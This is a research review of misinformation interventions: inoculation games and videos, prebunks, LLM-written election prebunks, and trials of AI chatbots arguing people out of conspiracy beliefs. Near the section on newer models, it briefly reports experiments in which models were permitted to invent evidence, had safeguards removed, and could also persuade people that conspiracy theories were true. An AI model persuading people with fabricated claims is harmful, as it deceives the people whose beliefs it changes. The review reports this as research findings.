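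Suppose that before some training, people call 70% of false items and 20% of true items false. Afterwards they call 80% of false items and 30% of true items false. The calculation uses a function z, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve:

d′ = z(share of false items called false) − z(share of true items called false)

Before: 0.524 − (−0.842) = 1.37

After: 0.842 − (−0.524) = 1.37

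After the training, people reject more false items because they are more likely to call any item false. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell true items from false ones, is exactly the same. As with the Zika corrections in Brazil, a test with only false items would not detect the extra doubt about true ones.

Adding true items and comparing the changes doesn't fully solve the problem. The next table also shows how the same people would answer if they were more trusting to begin with.

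| Readers' tendency | False items called false | True items called false | Gap | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very trusting | 39% | 5% | 34 points | 1.37 |
| Before training | 70% | 20% | 50 points | 1.37 |
| After training | 80% | 30% | 50 points | 1.37 |

If training moved people from the first row to the second, their rejection of false items would rise by 31 points and their rejection of true items by only 15. The difference between these increases comes entirely from a stricter cut-off, although it looks like better judgement.

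Extra doubt is harmful because most news that people see is true. If someone reads 950 true posts and 50 false ones, moving from the second row to the third means rejecting 5 more false posts and 95 more true ones. The harm could be greater for conspiracy beliefs, since a person who trusts ordinary news less may find it easier to believe that journalists are hiding something.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied this reasoning to five published studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* Participants had rated headlines on a scale, so the researchers used a measure that does not depend on a single cut-off. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen true headline is rated higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counted as half. Guessing would score 50%, and a reader with a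 d′ of 1.37 would score about 83%.

People who played one of the games improved on this measure by d = 0.17, but control groups, who played Tetris or did nothing, also improved by 0.09. The difference of 0.08 was not statistically significant. The tendency to call headlines false rose by 0.57 among players and 0.16 in the control groups, a significant difference of 0.41. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games mainly make people more suspicious of all news.

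Their result does not rule out a useful gain in sensitivity from the games, because the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.22 to 0.38 for the difference between players and controls. Many of the original studies used very few true headlines. Two experiments on *Bad News* used 18 false headlines and three true ones, and the original researchers left the true ones out of their main analysis. In the first evaluation of the game, the true headlines were so well known that people hardly doubted them before or after playing.

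Two later experiments support the critics. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) describes one, in which four teams of Canadian students repeated an earlier study with eight true tweets instead of three. Among the 180 people who played *Bad News*, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations, but belief in true tweets also fell, by 0.51. Players did not get better at telling the two apart.

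The other experiment followed up an Indian study of 1,002 participants, in which sensitivity had risen by 0.45. That study had used one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so sensitivity may have risen only because the second set was easier. In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants but swapped the order of the sets for half of them. They found no significant gain in sensitivity. However, each set contained only two true headlines, so the test was coarse.

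The strongest reply is *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), which re-analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable information without making them more inclined to call everything unreliable. The analysis is much larger than Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's and includes videos, which they did not examine. But *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford's newsletter article about the dispute, points out that all the data came from the inoculation researchers' own group. If their experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, adding more of them will not remove it.

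The preprint *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which covers a broader selection of methods, reaches the opposite conclusion. It combined individual answers from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Inoculation and media literacy training did not improve people's ability to tell true from false information, but made them more likely to call information false. Paying people for correct answers did improve that ability without making them more doubtful, which suggests that some people could already tell the difference but weren't trying very hard.

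Both analyses have many participants, so sample size cannot settle this. Their results depend on which experiments they include and which headlines those experiments used. The evidence that *Bad News* improves judgement is currently weak, because independent teams have not reproduced the effect. The evidence for videos is better, but outside researchers still need to test them with many true and false headlines that are equally hard to judge.

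Adding feedback to the games may help. In *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation for gamified inoculation interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and Maertens (2024) added practice in which players learn whether their judgements were right. According to Seabrooke and colleagues' summary of one of the experiments, sensitivity rose by a tiny amount (0.06) with the exercises and did not change significantly without them. The exercises may be more useful for limiting players' general suspicion, which rose by 0.16 with them and 0.35 without them.

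### How long protection lasts

Maertens and colleagues ran five experiments with 11,759 participants to find out how quickly inoculation wears off. In the first, 1,825 people estimated what percentage of scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. A misleading petition on its own lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. Among people who had first read an inoculation text about the scientific consensus, the estimate rose from 85% to 92% despite the petition.

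Other participants saw the petition about 8 or 29 days after the inoculation. A booster group read the inoculation text again after about 8 days. The table shows the effects compared with control groups, along with those for *Bad News* in the second experiment.

| Inoculation | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
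| *Bad News* | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |

About 52% of the text's effect remained after 8 days and 38% after 29 days. The fact-checks in Coppock's experiments faded at a broadly similar rate. The topics and measures differ, but the comparison gives little reason to think that a prebunk lasts much longer than a rebuttal. Maertens and colleagues found that the videos could also remain effective for a month, while the game's effect faded faster.

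The booster group clearly did better than the control group after 29 days. Its lead over people who had read the text once was 0.19 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The booster group had also read the text more recently, three weeks before the final test instead of four. A second reading probably helps, but this experiment doesn't show that it does more than delay the fading of the effect.

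The booster greatly improved people's memory of the text (d = 0.74 compared with a single reading) but had no detectable effect on their motivation to resist misinformation. Across the experiments, how much people remembered was the best predictor of how long the effect lasted, and motivation mattered less. These results don't fit the vaccine analogy well, because McGuire's theory gives the sense of threat a central role, and they look more like ordinary learning and forgetting. The climate text also told people the level of scientific agreement, so some people who later gave a high estimate may just have remembered the number.

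### Election fraud and prebunks written by AI

Election fraud suits prebunking well because the same rumours return at every election and officials know roughly when to expect them. Carey and colleagues (2025) tested prebunks of fraud claims in the United States and Brazil, and reported that they increased confidence in elections and reduced belief in fraud. In a further US experiment, the benefit seemed to come from the facts about election security rather than the warning. This is consistent with Maertens' experiments, in which memory was important, and with the September 11 study, in which facts worked better than logic.

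If prebunks work mainly because of the facts they contain, the main obstacle is writing enough of them in time. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) had an LLM write them. They gave it official answers to common questions about election security and an article promoting an election rumour. They revised their instructions until the prebunk needed no more editing, then used the same instructions for five rumours: voter fraud, inaccurate voter rolls, hacking, rigged voting machines, and the "blue shift", in which Democratic totals rise as counting continues.

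Before the 2024 US election, 4,293 registered voters read either a prebunk of one rumour or an unrelated LLM-written article about working from the office. Everyone then read a persuasive, human-written article promoting the rumour. They rated their belief in the rumour from 0 to 10 before and after reading.

| Group | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|
| Prebunk, then rumour | 4.85 | 4.78 |
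| Unrelated article, then rumour | 4.89 | 5.32 |

The gap of about half a point (d = 0.23) was smaller a week later but still statistically significant. Almost all of the initial gap came from the control group, whose belief rose by 0.43 points, while belief in the prebunked group fell by only 0.07. The prebunk therefore protected people well against the article they were about to read, but the experiment gives little reason to expect it to lower belief among people who would never have seen that article.

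Confidence in the national vote count was also 0.19 points higher in the prebunked group than in the control group, or about 2 points on a 0–100 scale. Confidence fell in both groups after the rumour article, but less in the prebunked group. The difference was no longer significant after a week. Stagnaro's course of two dozen lessons had an immediate effect about five times as large, but its participants did not have to read an article promoting fraud claims and spent much longer learning the facts.

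Prebunks that an LLM wrote without human help worked about as well as those written with it. An LLM can therefore produce a prebunk within minutes of a rumour appearing, as long as accurate information is available. Officials had already answered common questions about US elections, but after a sudden event, such as a shooting, nobody may know the facts yet, and an LLM has nothing reliable to put in the refutation.

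### People who already believe

For someone who already believes a theory, a prebunk is a rebuttal given before the next piece of propaganda. Researchers call this therapeutic inoculation. Most of the studies above include some believers, since most adults have heard claims of election fraud or climate denial, but the average result can differ from the effect on believers.

Linegar and colleagues found that prebunks worked about equally well for Republicans and Democrats. They also say that the effect came partly from firm believers, such as people whose ratings fell from 10 to 8. Some ratings of 10 would fall anyway through regression to the mean, so these people should be compared with control participants who also started at 10. The similar effect across parties is more reassuring, but party membership is only a rough guide to belief, and average belief before the prebunk was just below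 the middle of the scale.

Biddlestone and colleagues cite earlier research by Mason and others in which inoculation protected people however prone they were to conspiracy beliefs. That research used general conspiracy stories, and Biddlestone and colleagues suspect that belief in specific theories would have been harder to change. Their own climate study supports this suspicion, because it deliberately recruited deniers and neither prebunk lowered their belief in the climate conspiracy theory. The standard prebunk did not even increase belief that oil companies spread misinformation. The Koch article did, so people who reject an ordinary warning may listen to a story about a hidden plot, even if it does not change their existing belief.

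Modirrousta-Galian and Higham note that some direct comparisons favour prebunking and others favour debunking. Prebunking is most useful when a rumour is predictable and many people are still undecided. It may also make believers less certain, or at least keep them from becoming more certain when they meet new propaganda, but none of these experiments shows a large and lasting fall in an established conspiracy belief.

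## AI conversations that argue against a conspiracy belief

An LLM can respond to each believer's own reasons for thousands of people a day, which a fixed rebuttal or prebunk cannot do. In an AI debunking dialogue, researchers instruct an LLM to argue against a participant's specific conspiracy belief over several turns.

### The 2024 experiment, turn by turn

Costello and colleagues ran the first large trial between January and March 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Following the standard procedure, participants named a theory and their evidence for it, then rated the model's one-sentence summary. The researchers randomly assigned 60% of participants to the debunking dialogue and 40% to talk with the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs.

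The model received each participant's theory, rating and reasons, along with an instruction to "very effectively persuade" the person to give up the theory. It could not search the internet. The participant's reasons served as the opening message, so the model could address them in its first reply. If someone had written that explosives must have brought down the Twin Towers because burning jet fuel cannot melt steel, the model could answer that steel loses about half its strength long before it melts. The participant might then bring up the third tower, which no plane hit, and the model would have to explain that collapse too. All participants knew they were talking to an AI. After three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average, they rated the same sentence again.

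In the first experiment, belief fell by 21% in the treated group and by 1% in the control group. The difference was 16.8 points on the belief scale (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). About 27% of treated participants ended below the scale's midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group.

Participants in that experiment had first rated 15 famous conspiracy theories, which might have prompted some of them to name one. The second experiment left out this list and asked about conspiracy theories less directly. The groups differed by 12.3 points, and by 11.0 points in a supplementary sample from Lucid, a survey company whose respondents tend to be less attentive.

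In follow-up surveys 10 days and two months after the first experiment, the treated group's average belief was within one point of its level at the end of the conversation. By comparison, only about a third of the effect of Coppock's fact-checks remained after two weeks.

The dialogue reduced belief in 11 of the 12 most common types of theory, including those about fraud in the 2020 election (10.6 points) and COVID-19 (11.8 points). It had less effect on people who considered the theory important to their understanding of the world. Among those who gave the highest rating for importance, the effect was 5.8 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 11.4. People with more trust in AI and public institutions tended to change their beliefs more.

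### Other theories, intentions and accuracy

The effect spread to theories that the conversation had not covered. The clearest evidence comes from other theories on the list that participants had rated above 50 beforehand. Belief in these fell by 9.4 points in the treated group and 3.3 points in the control group, whose drop was probably due to regression to the mean. The gap between the groups was still 5.3 points after two months.

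A fall in belief across unrelated theories could reflect better judgement or more doubt about everything. The trial offers little evidence on which, because only about 1% of participants named a theory that was unambiguously true, such as MK-Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The dialogue raised their belief by 6.5 points on average, but the confidence interval ran from −39 to 52, so the true effect could be a large fall or a large rise.

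Treated participants also said they would be more likely to unfollow social media accounts that promote the theory (0.39 standard deviations) and to ignore or argue with people who believe it (0.42). Their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory did not change significantly, but few had been willing to begin with.

The researchers also tried to measure a real action by having GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory and asking the participant to sign it. They dropped this measure because human raters judged that only 199 of the 404 petitions clearly opposed the participant's theory. For example, a participant who thought the government was hiding aliens was asked to sign a call for more openness about aliens.

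In later experiments, Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their theory before and after talking with an LLM. After a debunking dialogue, the share who would probably publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would probably publish one against it rose by 22, though nobody published the posts.

A professional fact-checker examined all 128 claims that GPT-4 Turbo made in example conversations on 11 major topics, and rated 127 as true and one as misleading. This is reassuring, but the sample was small, and GPT-4 Turbo's training data probably included many refutations of such well-known theories. In the later experiments, an automated check of many more claims rated 4% as false when GPT-4o argued against a theory under instructions to be truthful. This figure is approximate because the checker was itself an LLM.

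The model was told to argue against the theory whether or not the theory was false. Justin Dollman, who analysed data from a public version of the chatbot, tried it on the unsettled theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. In *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025), he describes the replies as long, general and a little evasive. He got the best evidence only when he asked for the single fact most damaging to the theory.

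### The correction of the 2024 article

In June 2026 *Science* published an expression of concern about the article, a notice that warns readers while a journal investigates. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, describes two problems that made some of the article's figures difficult for others to reproduce. The published analysis did not apply the participant screening rules as the article described them, and a mistake in merging code added extra rows to the public dataset.

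The researchers had reported the problems to Science themselves, after others pointed out inconsistencies. They said their corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and approximate size. Costello told a reporter that none of the conclusions would change, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

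In September 2026 Costello and colleagues deposited the corrected data. The table compares the numbers of participants with those in the accepted manuscript.

| | Accepted manuscript | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 774 | 748 |
| Second experiment | 1,553 | 1,346 |
| Both | 2,327 (2,190 in the abstract) | 2,094 |
| With ratings before and after | Not stated | 2,044 |

The corrected abstract still reports a reduction in belief of about 20% that remained after two months, spread to other theories and changed intentions. The figures given above for particular outcomes come from the accepted manuscript, so the corrected ones may differ somewhat. The second experiment's estimate is more likely to have changed, because its sample shrank by 13%. But if the correction only removed people, then even if the effect on them had been 10 points larger than on everyone else, the estimate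 would fall only from 12.3 points to about 11.

Replications by other researchers are better evidence than a corrected analysis of the same data. Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. The article gives no sample sizes or effects, so the replications add some confidence but do not help establish how large the effect is.

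### Antisemitic theories

Conspiracy theories about Jews are often centuries old and closely tied to prejudice, so facts might have less effect on belief in them. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested this in January 2025 with 1,224 US adults who endorsed at least one of six such theories. They used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published the study as *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

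Participants gave very different reasons for the same belief. For example, 112 people discussed the "Great Replacement", a supposed plot to replace white Christians with other groups, and 60% of the claims they made in support of it came from only one person each. A leaflet answering the most common claims would have left most claims unanswered. For a theory about George Soros and the Rothschild family, the share was 31%, so a leaflet might do better there.

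One group had the debunking dialogue, and another talked with the model about working from home. A third only read a label calling their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory, without any counterevidence. The dialogue lowered belief by 13.1 points compared with the unrelated conversation (d = 0.64) and by 9.3 points compared with the label (d = 0.46). The label alone therefore lowered belief by about 4 points compared with the unrelated conversation. The dialogue was somewhat less effective for participants with the strongest antisemitic beliefs.

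About five weeks later, 896 of the participants answered a second survey. The treated group's average belief was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 just after it and 70.3 in the second survey. Rabb and colleagues estimated that 49% of the effect persisted, based on how closely each person's immediate change predicted their later change. The treated group's averages alone would give 80%, but belief had also fallen in the control group by the second survey, probably through regression to the mean.

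The dialogue did not significantly change how favourably participants overall felt towards Jews, but it raised favourability by 7.3 points among the 266 who started with an unfavourable view. The researchers had planned to test for such a difference, which makes this result more credible than a subgroup result found afterwards. However, a direct comparison of the groups at the second survey found no significant difference in favourability among these participants. With so few of them, the study could easily have missed a modest lasting effect.

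### Theories about shootings in the news

Debunkers have few facts to use just after a sudden event. Costello and colleagues tested AI debunking dialogues in this situation after two shootings. The first experiment began three days after a gunman wounded Donald Trump at a rally in July 2024 and included 472 people with conspiratorial views about the attack. The second began six days after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and included 1,042. The dialogues used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

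Half of the participants had a debunking dialogue of at least five rounds. A quarter had an unrelated conversation, and the rest read a list of 15 checked facts about the shooting, with references to news reports. The table shows the differences between the debunking group and the other two groups on scales from 0 to 100. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Trump: unrelated conversation | Trump: fact list | Kirk: unrelated conversation | Kirk: fact list |
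|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the participant's own words | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.5 | −6.5 |
| Belief in a cover-up or conspiracy | −7.0 | −3.2* | −7.5 | −5.9 |
| Belief in hidden factors | −7.6 | −4.5 | −7.6 | −6.2 |
| Trust in the official explanation | +2.4* | −0.1* | +5.1 | +2.2* |

The effects on belief are roughly half as large as in the 2024 trial. Judging from the first row, the fact list by itself lowered belief by only about one point more than an unrelated conversation. It was not written to answer anyone's particular theory, so a targeted rebuttal might have done better. The dialogue increased trust in the official account only in the experiment on Kirk's death, perhaps because the authorities had offered an explanation of the shooting.

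#### How the models argued with few facts

The researchers used an LLM to classify the models' sentences by strategy and checked its classifications against human ratings. They then compared the conversations about the Trump shooting with conversations about older theories from Costello and colleagues' *Just the Facts*. Almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, and the share of sentences using facts and logic was 9.7 percentage points lower in the conversations about the shooting. The shares were higher for sentences about how much was still unknown (by 7.2 points), advice to rely on credible sources (6.2 points) and questions that invited reflection (5.2 points), such as "What kind of evidence would support or challenge your suspicions?"

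More was known about Kirk's killer, and the model argued about his case much as it did about older theories, but with more warnings about the harm conspiracy theories do (7.4 points). The difference between the two shootings fits the idea that the models adapted to the available facts. But the second experiment also used a newer version of Gemini, which may argue differently on any topic. And because the researchers did not assign strategies at random, the comparison does not show that appeals to caution changed anyone's mind.

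A model can also get a recent event badly wrong. In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro told people that Kirk had not been murdered. Only seven of these involved conspiracy believers in the main analysis, and leaving them out barely changed the results. But this would be a serious failure for a public service, because a believer who sees its chatbot deny a widely reported killing has good reason to distrust whatever else it says.

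#### Weeks later

The follow-up surveys included questions about new events to test whether the dialogues had made people more cautious in general. Two months after the first attack on Trump, police caught a gunman hiding on one of his properties. Of the 462 believers assigned to a group in the first experiment, 270 answered questions about the second incident. Those who had received the debunking dialogue were less likely to say that only a powerful few would ever know the truth (odds ratio 0.52). If half of the control group held this view, this ratio would mean that about 34% of the treated group did.

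The Kirk follow-up gave weaker results. The earlier dialogue had no detectable effect on conspiracy beliefs about an attack on a Mormon church in Michigan that happened soon afterwards (−0.5 points, confidence interval −3.3 to 2.4). Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower in the treated group, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for who had returned. The Kirk follow-up deserves more weight than the Trump result because it was larger and preregistered.

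The dialogue about Kirk did not affect support for political violence. Support averaged only 12 out of 100 in the group that had the unrelated conversation, so it had little room to fall.

### Other teams, newer models and other countries

One small group of researchers, led by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, designed most of these trials. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) is an exception, by a Dutch and German team that included Philipp Schmid. The team suspected that the 2024 trial had been too easy a test, because its most common topic was the assassination of President Kennedy, which affects few people's lives today. They recruited people in the United States and the United Kingdom with negative attitudes towards COVID-19 vaccines, and analysed 554 who believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. They used Anthropic's Claude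 Sonnet 4 as the model.

Among participants who knew they were talking to an AI, belief fell by 7.1 points, while it rose by 0.8 in a control group that talked about the fire service. The difference of 7.9 points (d = 0.63) confirms the basic finding but is smaller than either result from the main 2024 experiments. About 12% of the treated participants ended below the midpoint, compared with fewer than 1% of the control group, which is about one additional sceptic for every nine people who had the conversation.

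Ballot and colleagues expected people to accept a correction more readily from a machine, but found the reverse. When they told participants that the chatbot was a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, the effect was 13.8 points. They excluded 87 people who doubted this story, so the remaining participants may have been more trusting than those in the other groups. In an earlier study, *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found the dialogue about equally effective whether the chatbot was labelled as an AI or a human.

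In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI dialogues could weaken belief in claims of fraud in the 2020 election, which are tied to party loyalty. They recruited 1,802 Republicans through Lucid who endorsed such claims. In two experiments before the 2024 election, dialogues tailored to each person's claim lowered belief more than an unrelated conversation or a simple statement that the claim was wrong. People with the strongest initial beliefs changed most.

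*Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT* (Conway, 2025), an independent study for a master's thesis, had a less encouraging result, with a median change of zero. It had only 15 participants in the debunking group and 10 in the comparison group, so it could reliably detect only a very large effect of about 1.2 standard deviations.

The table lists the trials that compared an AI debunking dialogue with an unrelated conversation and reported the difference in points. Sample sizes include all groups in each trial, and those for 2024 are the corrected figures.

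| Topic of the theories | Participants | Model | Fall in belief (points) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, first experiment of 2024 | 748 | GPT-4 Turbo | 16.8 | 1.15 |
| Any, second experiment of 2024 | 1,346 | GPT-4 Turbo | 12.3 | 0.79 |
| Antisemitic theories | 1,224 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.1 | 0.64 |
| Shooting of Trump | 472 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.0 | 0.38 |
| Killing of Kirk | 1,042 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 0.37 |
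| COVID-19 | 554 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.9 | 0.63 |

The topics and participants also differ between the rows, so the rows do not show which model is most persuasive. Costello and colleagues compared models more directly in 2026 by randomly assigning people to different ones. Claude Opus 4.6 lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok 4 by 18.5 and Gemini 3 Pro by 25.3. In an earlier experiment in the same series, GPT-4o lowered it by 12.9 points.

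Newer models may therefore be better at debunking, but three features of these experiments call for caution. Participants had picked theories they were unsure about, and there was no group with an unrelated conversation. The researchers had also given the models permission to invent evidence, so some of the persuasion may have rested on false claims. (The same models could also persuade people that a conspiracy theory was true.)

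There is little evidence from outside the United States. The main exception is the British participants in the COVID-19 experiment, who debated in English about a disease that both countries had experienced in similar ways. A dialogue might work differently in a country where the government actually controls the press, or in a language the model handles less well.

### Would it work on people who are not paid to talk?

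All these results depend on people agreeing to have the conversation. Participants in the large trials earned money by taking part in online studies, and the 2024 trial removed those who failed a writing test. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that few entrenched believers may choose to debate a chatbot, and that they did not test people active in conspiracy groups.

A public website, DebunkBot.com, offers the same conversation to anyone. Dollman reports that it attracted more than 30,000 visitors in the months after the 2024 article came out, but that most left without finishing. Among those who finished and shared their data, 61% became less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. There was no control group, so some of the changes in either direction may be due to chance.

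These visitors were also far from typical believers. About 68% leaned towards the Democrats, and more had a doctorate than had stopped their education after high school. Some did not believe the theory they entered, and others may have been joking. The website therefore shows that many people will try such a chatbot out of curiosity, but it provides little evidence of how committed believers would react.

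One proposal is to offer AI conversations where believers already are, such as in search results for conspiracy theories or in replies on social media. This would reach people who would never visit a debunking website, but they could leave after one sentence, whereas most participants in the trials stayed for the whole conversation.

### Were participants just being polite?

Rabb and colleagues argue that a demand effect does not explain their results. People who only read a label calling their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory also knew what the researchers thought of it, yet their ratings fell far less than those of people who had the dialogue.

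This is a good argument, but a chatbot that spends several minutes answering someone's points may create more pressure to concede than a single sentence does. The label could also have offended people and made them less cooperative. The results with a human label are also ambiguous. Participants may have found the supposed student more neutral, as their questionnaire answers suggest, or they may have been more reluctant to disappoint a person than a machine.

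The follow-up surveys provide stronger evidence, because two months after an eight-minute conversation, participants had little reason to keep up a polite answer, and many had probably forgotten the exact rating they gave. *Just the Facts* also found that announcing the chatbot's aim in advance did not increase the effect. Demand effects are therefore unlikely to explain most of the change, though they could account for a few points of it.

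### How much belief remains

Most participants still believed their theory after the conversation. In the first 2024 experiment, 73% of the treated group stayed at or above the midpoint of the belief scale, as did 88% in the COVID-19 experiment.

A smaller change can still matter. If the average ratings in the antisemitism study are treated as probabilities, the odds that the theory is true fell from about 4.6:1 before the conversation to 2.1:1 after it. A perfectly rational person would change their belief this much after seeing evidence that is 2.2 times as likely if the theory is false as if it is true. Several independent pieces of evidence this strong would make that person a sceptic. The trials gave participants only one conversation, so they do not show whether a second or third would lower belief by the same amount.

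The averages also combine people who changed a great deal with people who hardly changed. In the later GPT-4o experiments with unsure participants, some had a single conversation with a model that argued against the theory with its safeguards removed. Of these, 16% moved by 40 points or more, at least temporarily.

### People who left early or did not return

In some trials, more people quit during the debunking dialogue than during the other tasks. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left the debunking dialogue, three left the unrelated conversation and none left the fact list. The researchers counted everyone who quit as not having changed their belief. They also calculated how small the effects could be if those who quit would have responded worst. The effect on belief in participants' own theories remained clear compared with the unrelated conversation, but became uncertain compared with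 the fact list. In the 2024 trial, fewer than 4% of participants left early, and the rate did not differ significantly between groups.

More people had dropped out by the two-month survey in 2024, about 32% of the treated group and 31% of the control group. Those who returned had started with similar levels of belief to those who did not, but people may have been more likely to return if the conversation had impressed them. The researchers therefore recalculated the lasting effect as if people who missed the follow-up had gone back to their first rating, and still found an effect of 12.7 points. On the harsher assumption that the 32% missing after two months had all gone back, while the rest kept the full effect of 16.8 points, the average effect would be about 11 points.

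The larger uncertainty about persistence comes from differences between trials. Almost all of the effect remained after two months in the 2024 trial, but only about half remained after five weeks in the antisemitism study. The trials calculated persistence differently, and they used different conspiracy theories and AI models. Even the lower figure is better than that for Stagnaro's course on election security, which kept about a third of its effect after two weeks and took participants much longer to complete.

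## Which part of an AI conversation changes the belief

An AI debunking dialogue differs from a leaflet in several ways at once, and any of them might explain why it lowers belief:

- The model gives evidence and reasons against the theory.
- It tailors them to the reasons the person has given.
- It is patient and polite, which may build rapport.
- The person can object and get an answer over several turns.
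- People may trust a machine to be neutral or well informed.
- The model makes so many claims that people may give in to the sheer volume.

Researchers can separate these causes by removing one feature and keeping the others. If belief falls just as far without rapport, for example, rapport isn't necessary, though it could still help a little.

### Eight versions of one conversation

In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of eight versions of a three-round conversation with GPT-4. The analysis included 1,290 conspiracy believers.

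| Version | Participants | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard debunking dialogue | 333 | 10.9 |
| Model told to inform, not persuade | 127 | 11.6 |
| Model told to keep its replies short | 137 | 13.8 |
| Participants told they would debate the AI | 131 | 11.9 |
| Participants told the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 |
| Participants' own evidence left out of the rated statement | 164 | 13.3 |
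| Belief rated before participants explained their evidence | 137 | 10.3 |
| Model forbidden to use facts or reasoning | 129 | 3.8 |

Only the ban on facts clearly weakened the effect. Under this ban, the model could not use counterevidence, alternative explanations or any other appeal to reason, but it still had to say it thought the theory was false. It used stories, analogies and appeals to feelings instead. In 91% of its first messages, it asked participants to think about the people affected by the event, such as the victims of September 11.

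The model may have caused little of the remaining 3.8-point fall in belief. No group in this experiment had an unrelated conversation, whereas in the second experiment, belief fell by 1.4 points in a group that did. In a 2025 version of the paper, Costello and colleagues described the result of the ban as a null effect.

The similar results for the other versions rule out only large differences. Each comparison could reliably detect a gap of 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard dialogue's effect, but could easily have missed a feature that contributes 2 or 3 points.

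### Rapport without facts, and facts without rapport

To check what the instructions had changed, Costello and colleagues had an LLM rate the first message of each conversation on 16 persuasion strategies, which they combined into five groups. The model that could not use facts built about as much rapport as the standard one but scored 1.9 standard deviations lower on facts and evidence. The model told to inform used about as much evidence as the standard model but scored 1.4 standard deviations lower on rapport, and belief fell just as far.

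This is good evidence that rapport is not the main cause, and it agrees with the trials that tested empathy without AI. It doesn't show that rudeness would be harmless, because the researchers never told the model to be unpleasant. In the debate version, they changed only participants' expectations, not the model's instructions.

Differences between individual conversations also suggest that facts and evidence change beliefs. Belief fell 4.9 points more when the first message scored one standard deviation higher on facts and evidence, and 3.2 points more when it scored one standard deviation higher on citing sources and experts. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no clear association with belief change. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of versions, because theories with more facts against them may also be easier to give up for other reasons.

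Participants also explained their reactions in their own words. Those whose belief had fallen mostly mentioned facts and logic. Few of them credited the AI's manner, though people don't always know why they changed their minds. Many of the other participants complained that the replies lacked depth or evidence, and some thought the AI was biased.

### Whether people defer to a machine

Boissin and colleagues tested whether people change their minds because they trust a machine, in which case the same words should work less well from a human. In their study, 955 people had a two-round conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told some of them they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style.

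Belief fell by about 10 points among the 506 people who had named a conspiracy theory, and by 5 points among the 449 who had named another poorly supported belief, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. The deception worked only in part, since 45% of the "expert" group clearly described the speaker as human in their later comments, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

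Ballot and colleagues found that labeling the chatbot as human made the conversation nearly twice as effective against COVID-19 theories. They suggest that people care more about who is speaking when their own health is at stake, and that chatbots may have lost some of their reputation for neutrality since the earlier study. The two studies differ on whether a human label helps, but removing the AI label didn't weaken the effect in either, so special respect for machines cannot explain why these conversations work.

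Trust in AI still makes some difference. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 participants and found that the conversation's effect grew by 2.1 points with each step on a seven-point trust scale. But people whose trust was one standard deviation below average changed their belief by 10.7 points more than the control group.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether distrust of a chatbot weakens its corrections. The 2,144 American participants each held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, and discussed it with GPT-4.1. Some were randomly assigned to read beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their own political party. The strongest version of this warning reduced the correction by 28%, and the people who read it argued back more. Most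 of the correction remained, but a campaign that persuades believers that chatbots are partisan could still noticeably weaken AI debunking.

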